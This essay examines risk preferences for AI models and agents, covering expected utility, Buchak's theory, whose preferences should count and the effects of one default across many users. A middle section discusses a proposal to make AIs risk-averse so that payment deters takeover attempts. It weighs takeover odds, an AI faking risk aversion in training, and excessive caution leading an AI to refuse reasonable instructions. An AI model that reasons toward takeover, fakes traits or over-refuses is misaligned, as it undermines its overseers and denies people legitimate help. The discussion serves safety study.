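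Risk aversion is not an error by this standard, because expected utility allows any degree of it. But the theory does restrict how caution about small sums relates to caution about large ones. For example, someone with CARA utility who only just turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 has a coefficient a of about 0.0009. She would therefore also turn down an even chance of losing $800 or gaining any sum, however large. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin as strong evidence that diminishing utility can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. So either people's caution about small gambles is partly an error, or something other than the utility of money justifies it.

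Loss aversion is easier to criticise because it depends on a reference point, which a change of wording can move. People who take a sure $500 described as a gain often gamble when the same final amounts are described as losses. Loss aversion is also expensive for anyone who judges gambles one at a time. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, a person will refuse an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. Someone who took 100 such gambles would gain $2,500 on average, with less than a 2% chance of losing money overall.

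One defence of loss aversion is that losing money feels worse than never having had it, and this feeling is part of the outcome. Expected utility theory allows this, since utility can cover anything the person cares about. But the feeling may pass long before the financial effect does. An adviser should also distinguish loss aversion from fear of a loss that would cost the client her home, which is ordinary risk aversion. It is more useful to ask how a loss would affect her life than to multiply every loss by 2.25.

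Whether a model should copy a person's probability weighting depends largely on whether the person has misunderstood the odds. Tversky and Kahneman's students valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its expected value of $5. An adviser should correct someone who pays $14 because she thinks her chance is 13%, but someone who knows the chance is 5% and still gives it extra weight has no false belief to correct.

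### The case for weighting worse outcomes more heavily

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person can give outcomes weights that differ from their probabilities. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) summarises her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility* (REU), which adds a person's attitude to risk as a third component alongside utilities and probabilities.

She begins by rewriting expected utility. A chooser is certain to get at least the worst outcome, and each better outcome adds an increment that the chooser gets with some probability. Adding up the increments, each multiplied by the probability of getting it, gives the ordinary expected utility. Buchak then applies a risk function r to those probabilities:

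REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(p_i) × [u(x_i) − u(x_(i−1))]

Here x₁ is the worst outcome, the sum covers every better outcome in ascending order, and p_i is the probability of getting x_i or something better. The function r, which is unrelated to the CRRA coefficient r, never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. If r(p) = p², less likely improvements are discounted more heavily, so worse outcomes matter more than they do under expected utility.

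Buchak's example compares a stable but dull job with a utility of 4 to a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failure (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). The chance of at least moderate success is 80%, and the chance of at least great success is 30%.

- Expected utility: 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01
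- REU with r(p) = p²: 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10

An expected-utility maximiser narrowly prefers the start-up, while the cautious chooser takes the stable job. They agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, and disagree only about how much a chance of something better makes up for a risk of something worse. With r(p) = √p, the start-up would be worth 4.88.

The theory can also explain the *Allais paradox*, a pair of choices that expected utility cannot fit with any assignment of utilities. Many people prefer an acceptable prize for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of a good prize, an 89% chance of the acceptable one and a 1% chance of a bad one. The same people prefer a 10% chance of the good prize to an 11% chance of the acceptable one. If the bad prize has a utility of 0, both choices depend on whether 10% of the good prize's utility exceeds 11% of the acceptable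 prize's, so expected utility favors the gamble on the good prize in both cases or in neither. The theory produces both common preferences if the bad, acceptable and good prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and r(p) = p². The certain prize is then worth 1 and the first gamble 0.990, while the 10% chance of the good prize is worth 0.020 and the 11% chance of the acceptable one 0.012.

A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, published under the same title, lists three possible responses to the paradox: reject expected utility, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes until the theory fits. Buchak rejects expected utility as a general requirement. Her critics reply that people with such preferences can end up paying and getting nothing in return. Suppose a draw gives the same chooser the acceptable prize with a probability of 89%, and otherwise lets her pick between that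 prize and a 10-in-11 chance of the good one. Before the draw, she wants to pick the acceptable prize, because then she is certain to get it. But if she reaches the choice, the gamble is worth about 1.65 to her and the acceptable prize only 1, so she gambles. She would therefore pay in advance to remove an option that she would later pay to keep. Buchak argues that none of these objections shows that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. The problem is more serious for a model that makes long chains of decisions than for a person who makes one, unless the model can commit to a plan.

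The dispute is still open. In *Rational risk‐aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2023) argue that expected utility theory rules out some reasonable preferences and that Buchak's alternative is also inadequate.

It also affects what an adviser should infer from a client's answers. With r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money, Buchak's formula values an even chance of $100 at $25, as does the CRRA formula with a coefficient of 0.5. The two formulas agree on every gamble that pays either one prize or nothing, so an adviser can't tell which one fits the client by asking only about such gambles. They disagree if the calculation includes the client's other money. If she already has $10,000, the CRRA formula values the same gamble at just under $50, while Buchak's still values it at $25. Buchak's formula can therefore explain caution about small sums without implying extreme caution about large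 ones. Under it, the client would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, but would accept an even chance of losing $800 or winning more than $2,400.

Buchak's theory doesn't justify everything people do. Her conditions on r would allow someone to overweight small probabilities, as the students did, but the theory doesn't allow for a reference point that changes with the wording.

### What people choose and what they would choose on reflection

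One advantage of a model that copies people's choices is that anyone can check it by comparing its choices with theirs. Its developers also don't have to decide whether Buchak or her critics are right. If a widely used model "corrected" the Allais choices, it would impose a contested theory on millions of people, many of whom might have good reasons for their caution.

A model cannot faithfully copy a person's risk preferences, however, when she makes opposite choices about the same outcomes depending on how they are described. A saver might take a sure amount under one description and gamble under another, and her choices don't reveal which she wants. The model could instead aim for her *reflective preference*, which is what she would choose if she were calm, understood the odds and had seen both descriptions. Most people would probably want an adviser to use that standard if they were about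 to sell their investments in a panic.

Nobody can observe a reflective preference directly, but an adviser can look for one by showing the client both descriptions, restating the odds in plain terms and asking again a week later. If the client gives the same answer each time, that is fairly good evidence of her reflective preference. If her answer changes, she may have reflected, or she may be inconsistent, since people's answers to the same gambles change between sessions even when nobody has explained anything.

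The explanation can also persuade her when it was only meant to inform her. A researcher could test for this by finding people who make the Allais choices and giving half of them the argument for expected utility and the other half Buchak's argument. If each half agreed with the argument it was given, their considered answers would reflect the explanation more than their own preferences.

For example, Choukhmane and colleagues' participants held far less in shares than GPT-5.2 recommended. A model that faithfully copied their choices would leave their shareholdings that low, whether they dislike the risk or have just never heard of a diversified fund. A chatbot can find out which is true by explaining what such a fund is and asking what they want.

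A sensible rule for advisers would be to correct mistakes of fact, point out choices that reverse when the options are reworded, and accept any caution that remains. A simulation should do none of this, because it has to predict how people choose without advice.

### Risk aversion as a safety measure

Safety is another reason to give models a particular risk preference, whether or not it resembles a human one. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. The proposal is meant to protect against future systems that are *misaligned*, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

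They argue that a misaligned AI may have little to lose by trying to seize control, so developers should pay it for cooperating and let it spend the money, within limits, on whatever it wants. Paying a risk-neutral AI enough to cooperate would be impossibly expensive. If it thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept far less.

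Forethought recommends CARA utility, written as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. This function has a ceiling of 1. With a = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $394 a utility of 0.98, and even the whole universe has a utility of only 1. Suppose that the AI gives a takeover a 50% chance of success, expects to have nothing if it fails, and thinks there is a 51% chance that the developer will keep its promise to pay. A takeover then has an expected utility of 0.5. A promise of $394 has an expected utility of 0.51 × 0.98, which is very slightly more, so the AI cooperates. A larger prize wouldn't change its mind, because almost no utility is left to gain.

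If p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful takeover, the smallest sufficient payment is

x = −ln(1 − q/p) / a

The table gives this payment for a takeover chance of 50%. If p is no higher than q, no payment is enough.

| Chance of payment | a = 0.01 | a = 0.000001 | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $394 | $3.9 million | 98% of the universe |
| 60% | $179 | $1.8 million | 83% of the universe |
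| 90% | $81 | $0.8 million | 56% of the universe |

At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 equals about 10 cents a day. Even the AI with the much lower coefficient, which is almost risk-neutral about $1,000, would cost only about $1,000 a day.

CRRA utility with a coefficient of 0.5 has no ceiling, so a chance at a large enough prize always beats a fixed payment. Unlike CARA choosers, CRRA choosers also take larger gambles as they get richer. This is why Forethought calls CARA "a bad model of human preferences but a good alignment target". Under CARA with a = 0.01, an even chance of $100 is worth $38, close to the $36 that Tversky and Kahneman's students gave, but an even chance of $1,000, or of the whole universe, is worth only $69.

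More risk aversion isn't always safer. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10, with a 99% chance of success. With a risk-aversion coefficient of a = 0.01 it cooperates, but an AI ten times as risk-averse would try to steal the $10.

### Limits and objections

Forethought acknowledges that payments can't deter an AI that is nearly certain to succeed in a takeover. An AI with a = 0.01 and $800 to lose would attempt one if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. The proposal is therefore meant for earlier, weaker systems. Developers could pay these systems to reveal their real goals or to help make their successors safe.

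The training would also have to use small gambles and still work for enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested this on Qwen 3 8B. According to Forethought, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. The result is encouraging, but the high stakes were hypothetical, and a model may choose differently when it has a real opportunity to take over.

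Michael Dickens, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Risk Averse AIs*, objected that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system any particular preferences, and that developers who did know how could presumably give it good goals instead. Thornley replied that the chance of success only has to be high enough to make the attempt worthwhile, and that it is probably higher for less powerful systems. His reply has some merit, because checking whether a choice between two gambles fits a formula is much easier than checking whether a million lines of code do what someone asked. But an AI that understood its situation could fake risk aversion during training, as it could fake any other trait.

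A commenter on the forum LessWrong responded to *Risk Averse AIs* by arguing that risk-seeking systems might be preferable, because they would attempt takeovers that were likely to fail, and a failed attempt would give people much clearer evidence of danger than a deal made in a laboratory. Thornley replied that this would mean accepting a real chance that an attempt succeeds, and that developers could get evidence more safely by giving an AI money and watching what it buys. The commenter still considered a failed takeover much stronger evidence, but on balance preferred risk-averse systems to risk-neutral ones if developers could reliably produce them. The commenter also worried that a very cautious AI might avoid deals altogether.

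It is also hard to pay an AI for work that people can't evaluate. A developer could promise a bonus for safety research that later turns out well, but an AI that already has $500 is 99.3% of the way to its maximum utility, so the bonus can add at most 0.7%. Thornley accepts that the AI would reject any plan that put its basic payment at even a 0.7% risk. He suggests paying the basic sum almost regardless of the plan, or paying less. With $100, the AI would still turn down a takeover with a 63% chance of success, and a bonus would have more effect. He also accepts that an AI that tries its best may still do the research badly.

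CARA would be a bad preference for managing a client's savings, since an AI with it would value an even chance of a million dollars at $69. Forethought proposes making the AI risk-averse only about its own resources. Hedge funds already use bonuses to make cautious traders act almost risk-neutrally with the fund's money, and developers could pay an AI in a similar way. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 already chose differently for themselves and for a person, but both were more cautious for the person. It is uncertain whether training can keep an AI's risk preferences for itself separate from those it uses for others, since nobody has shown that training one leaves the other unchanged.

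### The cost of too much caution

Excessive caution is easy to overlook because a client can see a loss in her account but not a gain she missed, even a large one. If shares returned a steady 6% a year and bonds a steady 2%, $10,000 would grow over 40 years to about $35,000 with 30% in shares and the rest in bonds, and to about $60,000 with 65% in shares. Some clients would willingly give up that $25,000 for smaller swings in value. But if a model recommends the cautious portfolio only because post-training taught it to sound careful, clients give up the money without choosing to.

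Research funding suffers more, since most ambitious projects fail. A project might cost $1 million and have a 10% chance of producing $30 million in benefits. Its average benefit is three times its cost, but someone with a CRRA coefficient of 0.5 who considered only this project would value it at $300,000 and decline. Twenty such independent projects would have an 88% chance of at least one success, and one success would more than cover the cost of all twenty. A model that applied an ordinary person's caution to each proposal separately would reject them all.

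A CARA chooser who declines one such project also declines all twenty together. Forethought counts this as an advantage because an AI with CARA utility would stay cautious even when considering many gambles at once, but the same property would be a serious fault in a research funder.

Extreme caution can also lead an AI to refuse reasonable instructions. Under CARA with a = 0.01, a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000 outweighs an otherwise certain gain of any size. Forethought warns that an AI with this attitude to risk that cared only about human welfare might refuse a hugely beneficial action because of a tiny risk of disaster, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse future. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare unless rules and human instructions constrain the AI.

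In medicine, it matters whether the caution is the patient's or the model's. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* observes that most people would think it permissible to prefer 30 units of some good, such as healthy years of life, to an even chance of 100 or nothing, even if every unit is equally valuable. Suppose one treatment adds three years of life for certain and another has an even chance of adding ten years or none. Across 1,000 patients, the certain treatment adds 3,000 years and the risky one about 5,000. If all the patients prefer the certain treatment, a model that recommends the risky one because its average is higher ignores what they want. If the model recommends the certain treatment without asking, any patients who would have taken the risk lose an average of two years each.

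## Whose risk preferences should count

Suppose a father of two asks an AI agent to move his family's $80,000 savings into a single cryptocurrency. He knows he could lose most of the money, but he wants to take the chance, even though most people wouldn't. His wife and children would share any loss, the company that built the agent might face a lawsuit, and a financial regulator might prefer to ban such trades. The agent can't follow all of these preferences, so somebody has to decide whose should count.

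### Five candidates

The father has the most obvious claim to have his preferences count, because he is the user and has thought about what he wants. Sensible people differ widely in how much risk they accept, and an agent that overrules them treats an ordinary difference as a mistake. But the result will also affect other people.

The average person's preference is a natural default when the agent knows nothing about its user, because a default near the middle of the population serves fewer people badly than one at either end. However, "average" can mean several things, and an average may suit hardly anyone well.

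The people who bear the consequences, here the wife and children, can object that nobody should gamble with money they depend on without asking them. But if everyone affected could veto a decision, almost nothing would be allowed, since even driving to work exposes strangers to a small risk.

The developer knows how the agent tends to fail and shares the blame when it does. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares the developer to a financial adviser, who can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency but doesn't have to help him do it. But the developer's interests differ from the user's. Clients are more likely to sue over money they lost than over gains they missed, so a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to make its agent too cautious.

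A regulator can consider what happens when millions of people use the same agents, and in a democracy voters have some control over the regulator. But its rules impose one view on people who reasonably disagree. A rule strict enough to stop this father might also stop a rich bachelor who could afford the loss.

### A proxy or a ready-made tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to divide control between the user and the developer. A *proxy* represents its user and should take the risks the user would take. An *off-the-shelf tool* comes with a risk preference that the developer has set or limited, and the user chooses among the available tools.

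Whether the tool or the proxy is the better model depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious saver learns that her adviser made a reckless bet with her pension and won. If she was cautious only as a way of getting money, she seems to have lost nothing, which favours the tool. If she also cares about not being exposed to risk, the adviser took something from her even though she is now richer, which favours the proxy. The first view looks more permissive here than it is because the bet succeeded. Before anyone knew the result, she had good reason to object on either view, since the bet was a bad way to get what she wanted.

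The menu of funds in a workplace pension is a familiar example of the tool model. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce three model portfolios from the American broker Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014.

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Bonds and cash | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| $10,000 grows to | $389,519 | $676,126 | $892,028 |
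| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

The saver can choose among quite different levels of risk, but no portfolio consists entirely of shares, and none would satisfy the father.

A menu this short seems too crude for people whose preferences fall between the options, but the cost to them may be small. A common approximation for someone with a CRRA coefficient of r is

value of a portfolio = expected return − ½ × r × variance

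If shares return 4 percentage points a year more than a safe account, with a standard deviation of 20%, the ideal proportion to hold in shares is 1/r. Someone with an r of 2.2 would want about 45% in shares but would have to choose between 30% and 60%. Either choice would be only as bad for her as losing about 0.1 percentage points of return a year.

Ready-made tools are also easier to test than a proxy tailored to one person, which has no track record across many users. The developer of an AI travel agent could offer a cautious and a bold version and publish how often each version's users miss their flights. American rules already require many workplace pension plans to show each fund's returns over one, five and ten years beside a benchmark.

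Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the tool model, mainly because proxies could copy reckless users and because individual risk preferences are hard to measure. OpenAI, which funded their work, has an interest in how much control developers keep. However, they also argue that a developer that sets an agent's risk preference takes on more of the responsibility for what the agent does, so their recommendation doesn't simply suit developers.

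Many arrangements fall between the two. An agent could copy its user's risk preferences within fixed limits, start from a default and adjust partway towards those preferences, or become more cautious as the stakes rise. All of these require some information about what the user wants.

### What people's answers and actions reveal

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers not to fit an agent to a user's choices between hypothetical lotteries. They consider actual behaviour a more valid guide to the user's risk preferences, and general statements about willingness to take risks a more reliable one. Their main evidence that such statements are more reliable is a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Dohmen and colleagues, in which answers to a single question, on a scale from 0 to 10, helped predict choices in experiments with real money.

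They propose that an agent ask this question first and use the answer to put the user in one of five classes. For an international flight, someone who answers 0 or 1 would arrive at the airport six hours early, someone who answers 4 to 6 three hours early, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour early. The agent would then learn from the user's behaviour, but only within one area, so it wouldn't move a user's pension into riskier shares because she likes to arrive at the airport at the last minute.

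This fits the evidence that Bagaïni and colleagues collected, in which survey questions were much more reliable than behavioural tasks. But an answer of "7" doesn't determine how early to arrive or how many shares to hold. The developer has to decide that, so the agent partly reflects the developer's judgment about risk even when it seems to follow the user. At a reliability of 0.61, people near the edge of a class would also often be classified differently if the agent asked again.

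Actual behaviour is also an imperfect guide to risk preferences. A record of trades doesn't show which alternatives the user considered, and it includes mistakes such as selling in a crash. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest combining observation with questions. After a bad result, for example, the agent could explain that the result had a 20% chance and ask whether the user still wants it to make such decisions. It should ask after good results too, because someone who has just lost money may want more caution than she would a month later.

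### One decision or a hundred

Even an agent that knew every user's risk preference exactly would face a further problem. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering a colleague an even bet to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but he was willing to take 100 such bets. Together they pay $5,000 on average, and he would lose money only if he won 33 or fewer. The chance of that is

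P(33 or fewer wins) = Σ C(100, k) / 2^100 ≈ 0.0004

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 33 and C(100, k) is the number of ways to win exactly k bets. He would therefore lose money overall only about 0.04% of the time.

Samuelson thought his colleague had made a mistake. Someone who would refuse the bet at any level of wealth he might reach would refuse the 100th, whatever had happened in the first 99. That would make the 99th bet the last, so he would refuse it too, and so on back to the first. Loss aversion can explain the colleague's answer, though, if he looks only at the total of the 100 bets, which is almost never a loss.

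The philosopher Johanna Thoma points out that the user of an AI agent may face the bet only once, while the designer decides on all 100 because the agent will make the same decision for many users. The user may reasonably refuse the bet. Accepting all 100 is almost certain to give the better total, so the designer has a reason to make the agent nearly risk-neutral, even if every user would refuse. Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem*: the question of whether the agent acts for the user or the designer. Neither is being inconsistent, so better reasoning won't remove the conflict.

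Whether the designer's total should matter depends on who receives it. If 100 users each take one bet with a 50% chance of losing $100, about 50 of them will lose. The near-certain overall gain doesn't help those users unless the winners compensate them.

One of Thoma's examples uses the same arithmetic but leads to a different answer. A rescue service can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Over 100 such decisions, the certain option saves 100 people and the risky one saves 150 on average, with the same 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. Suppose the first accident has one victim and the second has three. Someone equally likely to be any of the four survives 25% of the time if the team always takes the certain option, and 37.5% if it always takes the risky one. Before anyone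 knows who will be in which accident, the risky policy, which the designer prefers, is better for everybody.

The designer's argument also applies when one person faces many small risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that automation could allow people to make far more decisions of the same kind, which would make caution about each one less sensible. A user whose agent makes hundreds of small purchases a year sees the whole series herself, so she has the same reason as the designer to want the agent to be close to risk neutral.

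But the bets must be largely independent. If a single coin toss decided all 100, the user would have a 50% chance of losing $10,000. If any two bets had a correlation of 0.3, the chance of an overall loss would still be between a quarter and a third by a rough calculation, and adding more bets would hardly reduce it. Shares tend to fall together, so a designer can't justify risk neutrality with people's pensions by pointing to the number of users.

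### More than one average

A developer that wants to avoid choosing between users might give its agent the risk preference of the average person. But even two people's preferences can be averaged in more than one way. Suppose their CARA coefficients are 0.01 and 0.03, and they jointly own a gamble that is equally likely to pay $200 or nothing. If they split any prize equally, the gamble is worth $38.00 to the less cautious person and $21.50 to the more cautious one, or $59.50 together.

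They can do better if the bolder person takes more of the risk. Under CARA, the efficient shares are proportional to 1/a, so the bolder person should take three quarters of the prize. The gamble is then worth $49.20 to one and $16.40 to the other, or $65.60 together, and the bolder person gains enough to compensate the other for accepting a smaller share. Two people with identical preferences who split the prize equally would put the same total value on it if each had a coefficient of

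2 / (1/0.01 + 1/0.03) = 0.015

The ordinary average of the two coefficients is 0.02. An agent that used this average would value the gamble at $56.60 for the pair and choose a sure $60 over it, although both people could be better off with the gamble.

The ordinary average is sometimes right. If the two must split the prize equally, the coefficient that matches their combined valuation is about 0.018, and it gets closer to 0.02 as the stakes get smaller. An agent that manages a shared fund therefore needs to know both how much risk each member likes and how the members will divide gains and losses. If the members invest separately, it is better not to average their preferences.

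Training on people's ratings combines preferences in another way. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a safe answer and 40% a risky one. A reward model that fits these ratings scores the safe answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A language model trained only to get the highest score will give the safe answer every time.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but it may not help much. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving the safe one are

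(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/b)

where b sets the strength of the penalty, as in DPO. With b at 1, the model gives the safe answer 60% of the time. With b at 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, and the preference of the 40% has almost disappeared.

If users have the same preferences as the raters, a model that always gives the safe answer suits 60% of them, while one that reproduces the 60–40 split at random suits only 52%. A model that asks users which they prefer could suit nearly all of them. The pooled ratings don't show whether 40% of people have a lasting preference for risk or whether everyone prefers the risky answer 40% of the time. Developers could find out by recording who gave each rating and showing the same raters several similar questions.

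### Whose preferences the models have learned

The raters may also differ from the users. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, about 40 contractors supplied the ratings and example answers. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and a typical pair agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Developers now collect ratings on a much larger scale and in other ways, but a larger group of raters isn't necessarily more representative.

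*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained on human ratings leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and well-paid people, and poorly matched the views of people over 65 and widowed people. Opinions about politics and society are not risk preferences, and the models tested are several generations old. But the result is consistent with Fedyk and colleagues' finding that models' investment preferences resembled those of younger people with high incomes. If this pattern holds for current models, their defaults will suit retired people especially badly, who have the least time to recover from a loss.

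### Countries and groups as a guide

A developer might use a different average risk preference for each country. The largest source of data for these averages is the Global Preference Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports that preferences differ substantially between countries but even more within them.

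This limits how much an agent can infer about a person's risk preferences from their country. If preferences vary more within countries than between them, country accounts for less than half of the total variation, and an agent that knew only a user's country would reduce the typical error of its guess by less than 30%. Some of the variation within countries may come from noise in people's answers, so country could predict their true preferences somewhat better than this suggests, but it would still leave most of the differences between compatriots unexplained.

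Falk and colleagues found that preferences vary with age, gender and cognitive ability, but that these relationships partly depend on the country. A rule that an agent learned from Americans may therefore be wrong for users in Indonesia, even if it is right on average in the United States.

According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a blog summary of recent research, wealthier people within a country are often more willing to take risks, but the average willingness to take risks is often lower in more developed countries. An agent that compared countries could conclude that wealth makes people cautious, and then recommend too few shares to wealthy clients in every country. The summarized paper, *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* by Becker, Borner and colleagues, also points to evidence that people acquire these differences through their culture. A person who grew up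 in one country and lives in another may therefore fit neither country's average.

Clatterbuck and colleagues list data about groups as one possible starting point for an agent, but they warn that using it can amount to stereotyping and that its errors may fall more heavily on some people than on others. A mistake in their own paper shows how easily such generalizations go wrong. They write that tall people tend to be more risk-averse, but the German survey they cite found that taller people were more willing to take risks.

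Data on group differences in risk preferences is more useful for checking an agent than for advising a person. It can show, for example, whether an agent treats men and women more differently than the evidence supports. Asking a client directly about risk is fairer, and usually more informative, than inferring their preferences from characteristics such as gender.

### When the agent hasn't asked

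Sometimes the agent has to act before it knows the user's risk preference. Buchak argues that in such cases we should choose as if the person had the most cautious reasonable preference. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote her example of a driver who discovers that the seat belts in the back of her car are broken. She would need her passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but she could have the belts repaired and arrive late without asking, even if all of them would have preferred to ride without belts.

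Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this rule counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of denying them gains. A bold client whose agent keeps her money in bonds has lost a chance at something she values. Treating that loss as unimportant already requires a very cautious view of risk, so using the rule to justify caution is partly circular.

A calculation with the earlier figures for shares partly supports both sides. Suppose half of an agent's users have an r of 5 and would ideally hold 20% in shares, while the others have an r of 2 and would ideally hold 50%. Giving a cautious user the 50% portfolio is as bad for her as losing 0.9 percentage points of return a year, while giving a bold user the 20% portfolio is as bad for him as losing 0.36 points. Erring towards risk is therefore worse, as Buchak's rule implies. But the default with the lowest combined loss is about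 29% in shares, which is below the midpoint of 35% but above the 20% that the cautious users would like.

Financial regulators often require advisers to ask about a client's risk tolerance instead of assuming a default. In the European Union, a firm that gives investment advice must learn about the client's knowledge, finances, aims and risk tolerance before recommending an investment. American brokers also have to consider a client's risk tolerance. Whether such rules cover a general-purpose chatbot depends on the country and on the service the chatbot offers. Under the European rule, a model would have had to ask most of Choukhmane and colleagues' participants about their risk preference before answering.

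These rules also distinguish a client's willingness to take risks from the ability to bear losses. The father is willing to lose $80,000, but his family may not be able to pay the rent if he does. An agent that copied only his risk preference would not account for this, even if it had measured that preference accurately. His consent also means little unless he understands the odds, and it covers only his own share of the loss.

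### Risks to other people

Many risks fall mainly on people who never agreed to use the agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose user hates being late. The car calculates that driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time. An agent that copies its user's caution about lateness can therefore be reckless with everyone else on the road.

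Another of Thoma's examples shows why the user's preference shouldn't settle such cases. A self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Some drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such encounters, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The people at risk have a much stronger claim than the car's owner, and most of them would presumably want the policy that gives them the better chance of survival.

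That policy could still be unfair, because it might place most of the danger on the same people. If cars always protected other cars at the expense of pedestrians, for example, people who can't afford a car would bear the risk while others got the benefit. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's condition that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary driving may meet this condition, since most people who face the risks of traffic also benefit from it, but an agent that gambles with a family's rent money for one member's excitement probably does not.

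The user's preference therefore deserves the most weight when the user bears nearly all of the risk. As more of the risk falls on others, the agent should give more weight to limits those people could accept. The developer can build in such limits but shouldn't be the only one to set them, because it profits from the agent and the people at risk may not be its customers.

### Who is responsible for harm

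If the father loses the $80,000, he might blame the agent, and the developer might blame him. Some philosophers worry that autonomous systems will create a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody is answerable for the harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that such gaps often close once we treat the agent's action as something people and the agent did together. Responsibility then depends on who could supervise the agent and who understood the risks.

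Formal supervision isn't enough, however. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian while a test driver was supposed to be watching the road. According to the reports that Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that the driver believed was active, and the car alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the collision. American investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety culture, but only the driver was charged.

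A developer of financial agents could shift the blame in a similar way by asking users to approve forty trades in ten seconds. For approval to count, the user needs time, a clear account of what could go wrong and a realistic chance to say no. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a developer might also reduce its legal liability by building proxies, which copy their users, instead of tools, but it would still be morally responsible for giving reckless people a more effective way to cause harm.

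Thoma sees a further difficulty in dividing responsibility between designers and owners. It seems unfair to blame the designer for the total number of deaths if that number rises because cars copy their owners' caution, or to blame the owner if a risk-neutral car takes a gamble that the owner would have refused. A partial answer is to hold each party responsible for the decisions it controlled, so that the designer answers for the general policy and the owner for choices such as whether to use the car in fog.

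### One default for millions of people

Human advisers make mistakes, but not all in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 advisers each recommend putting too much or too little in shares, typically by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average recommendation across their clients will be off by only about 0.3 points. If a single model advises all those clients and its default is 10 points too low, the average will be off by 10 points.

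Competition between developers may not provide much variety either. In Choukhmane and colleagues' study, advice from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were built by different companies, implied almost the same degree of risk aversion. A person who asks one model for a second opinion on the other's advice may get an answer that reflects nearly the same risk preference.

A shared default can also move markets. If 10 million people each let an agent manage $50,000, and an update lowers the proportion the agents prefer to hold in shares by 5 percentage points, the agents will try to sell $25 billion of shares. Prices could fall before most of them have sold, and agents that react to falling prices might then sell more. Recommendations that would suit each user individually could harm everyone when many agents act on them at once.

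Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that large numbers of risk-seeking agents might drive up prices and force cautious people to take risks they dislike to participate in the market. They compare this to fast traffic in Chicago, where careful drivers have to speed because driving much slower than everyone else is dangerous. If this happened in a market, people's choices would no longer show what they wanted before the agents arrived, and a new model trained on those choices would learn a preference that earlier models had helped to create.

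The concentration of decisions is a political problem as well as a financial one. Voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, but they have no such power over the company that sets a model's default, and they may not know what the default is. Developers could at least publish it, for example by listing the model's certainty equivalents for a standard set of gambles and the portfolios it recommends to a standard set of clients. They could also announce changes in advance and phase them in, so that users have time to choose a different setting and millions of agents don't trade on the same day.
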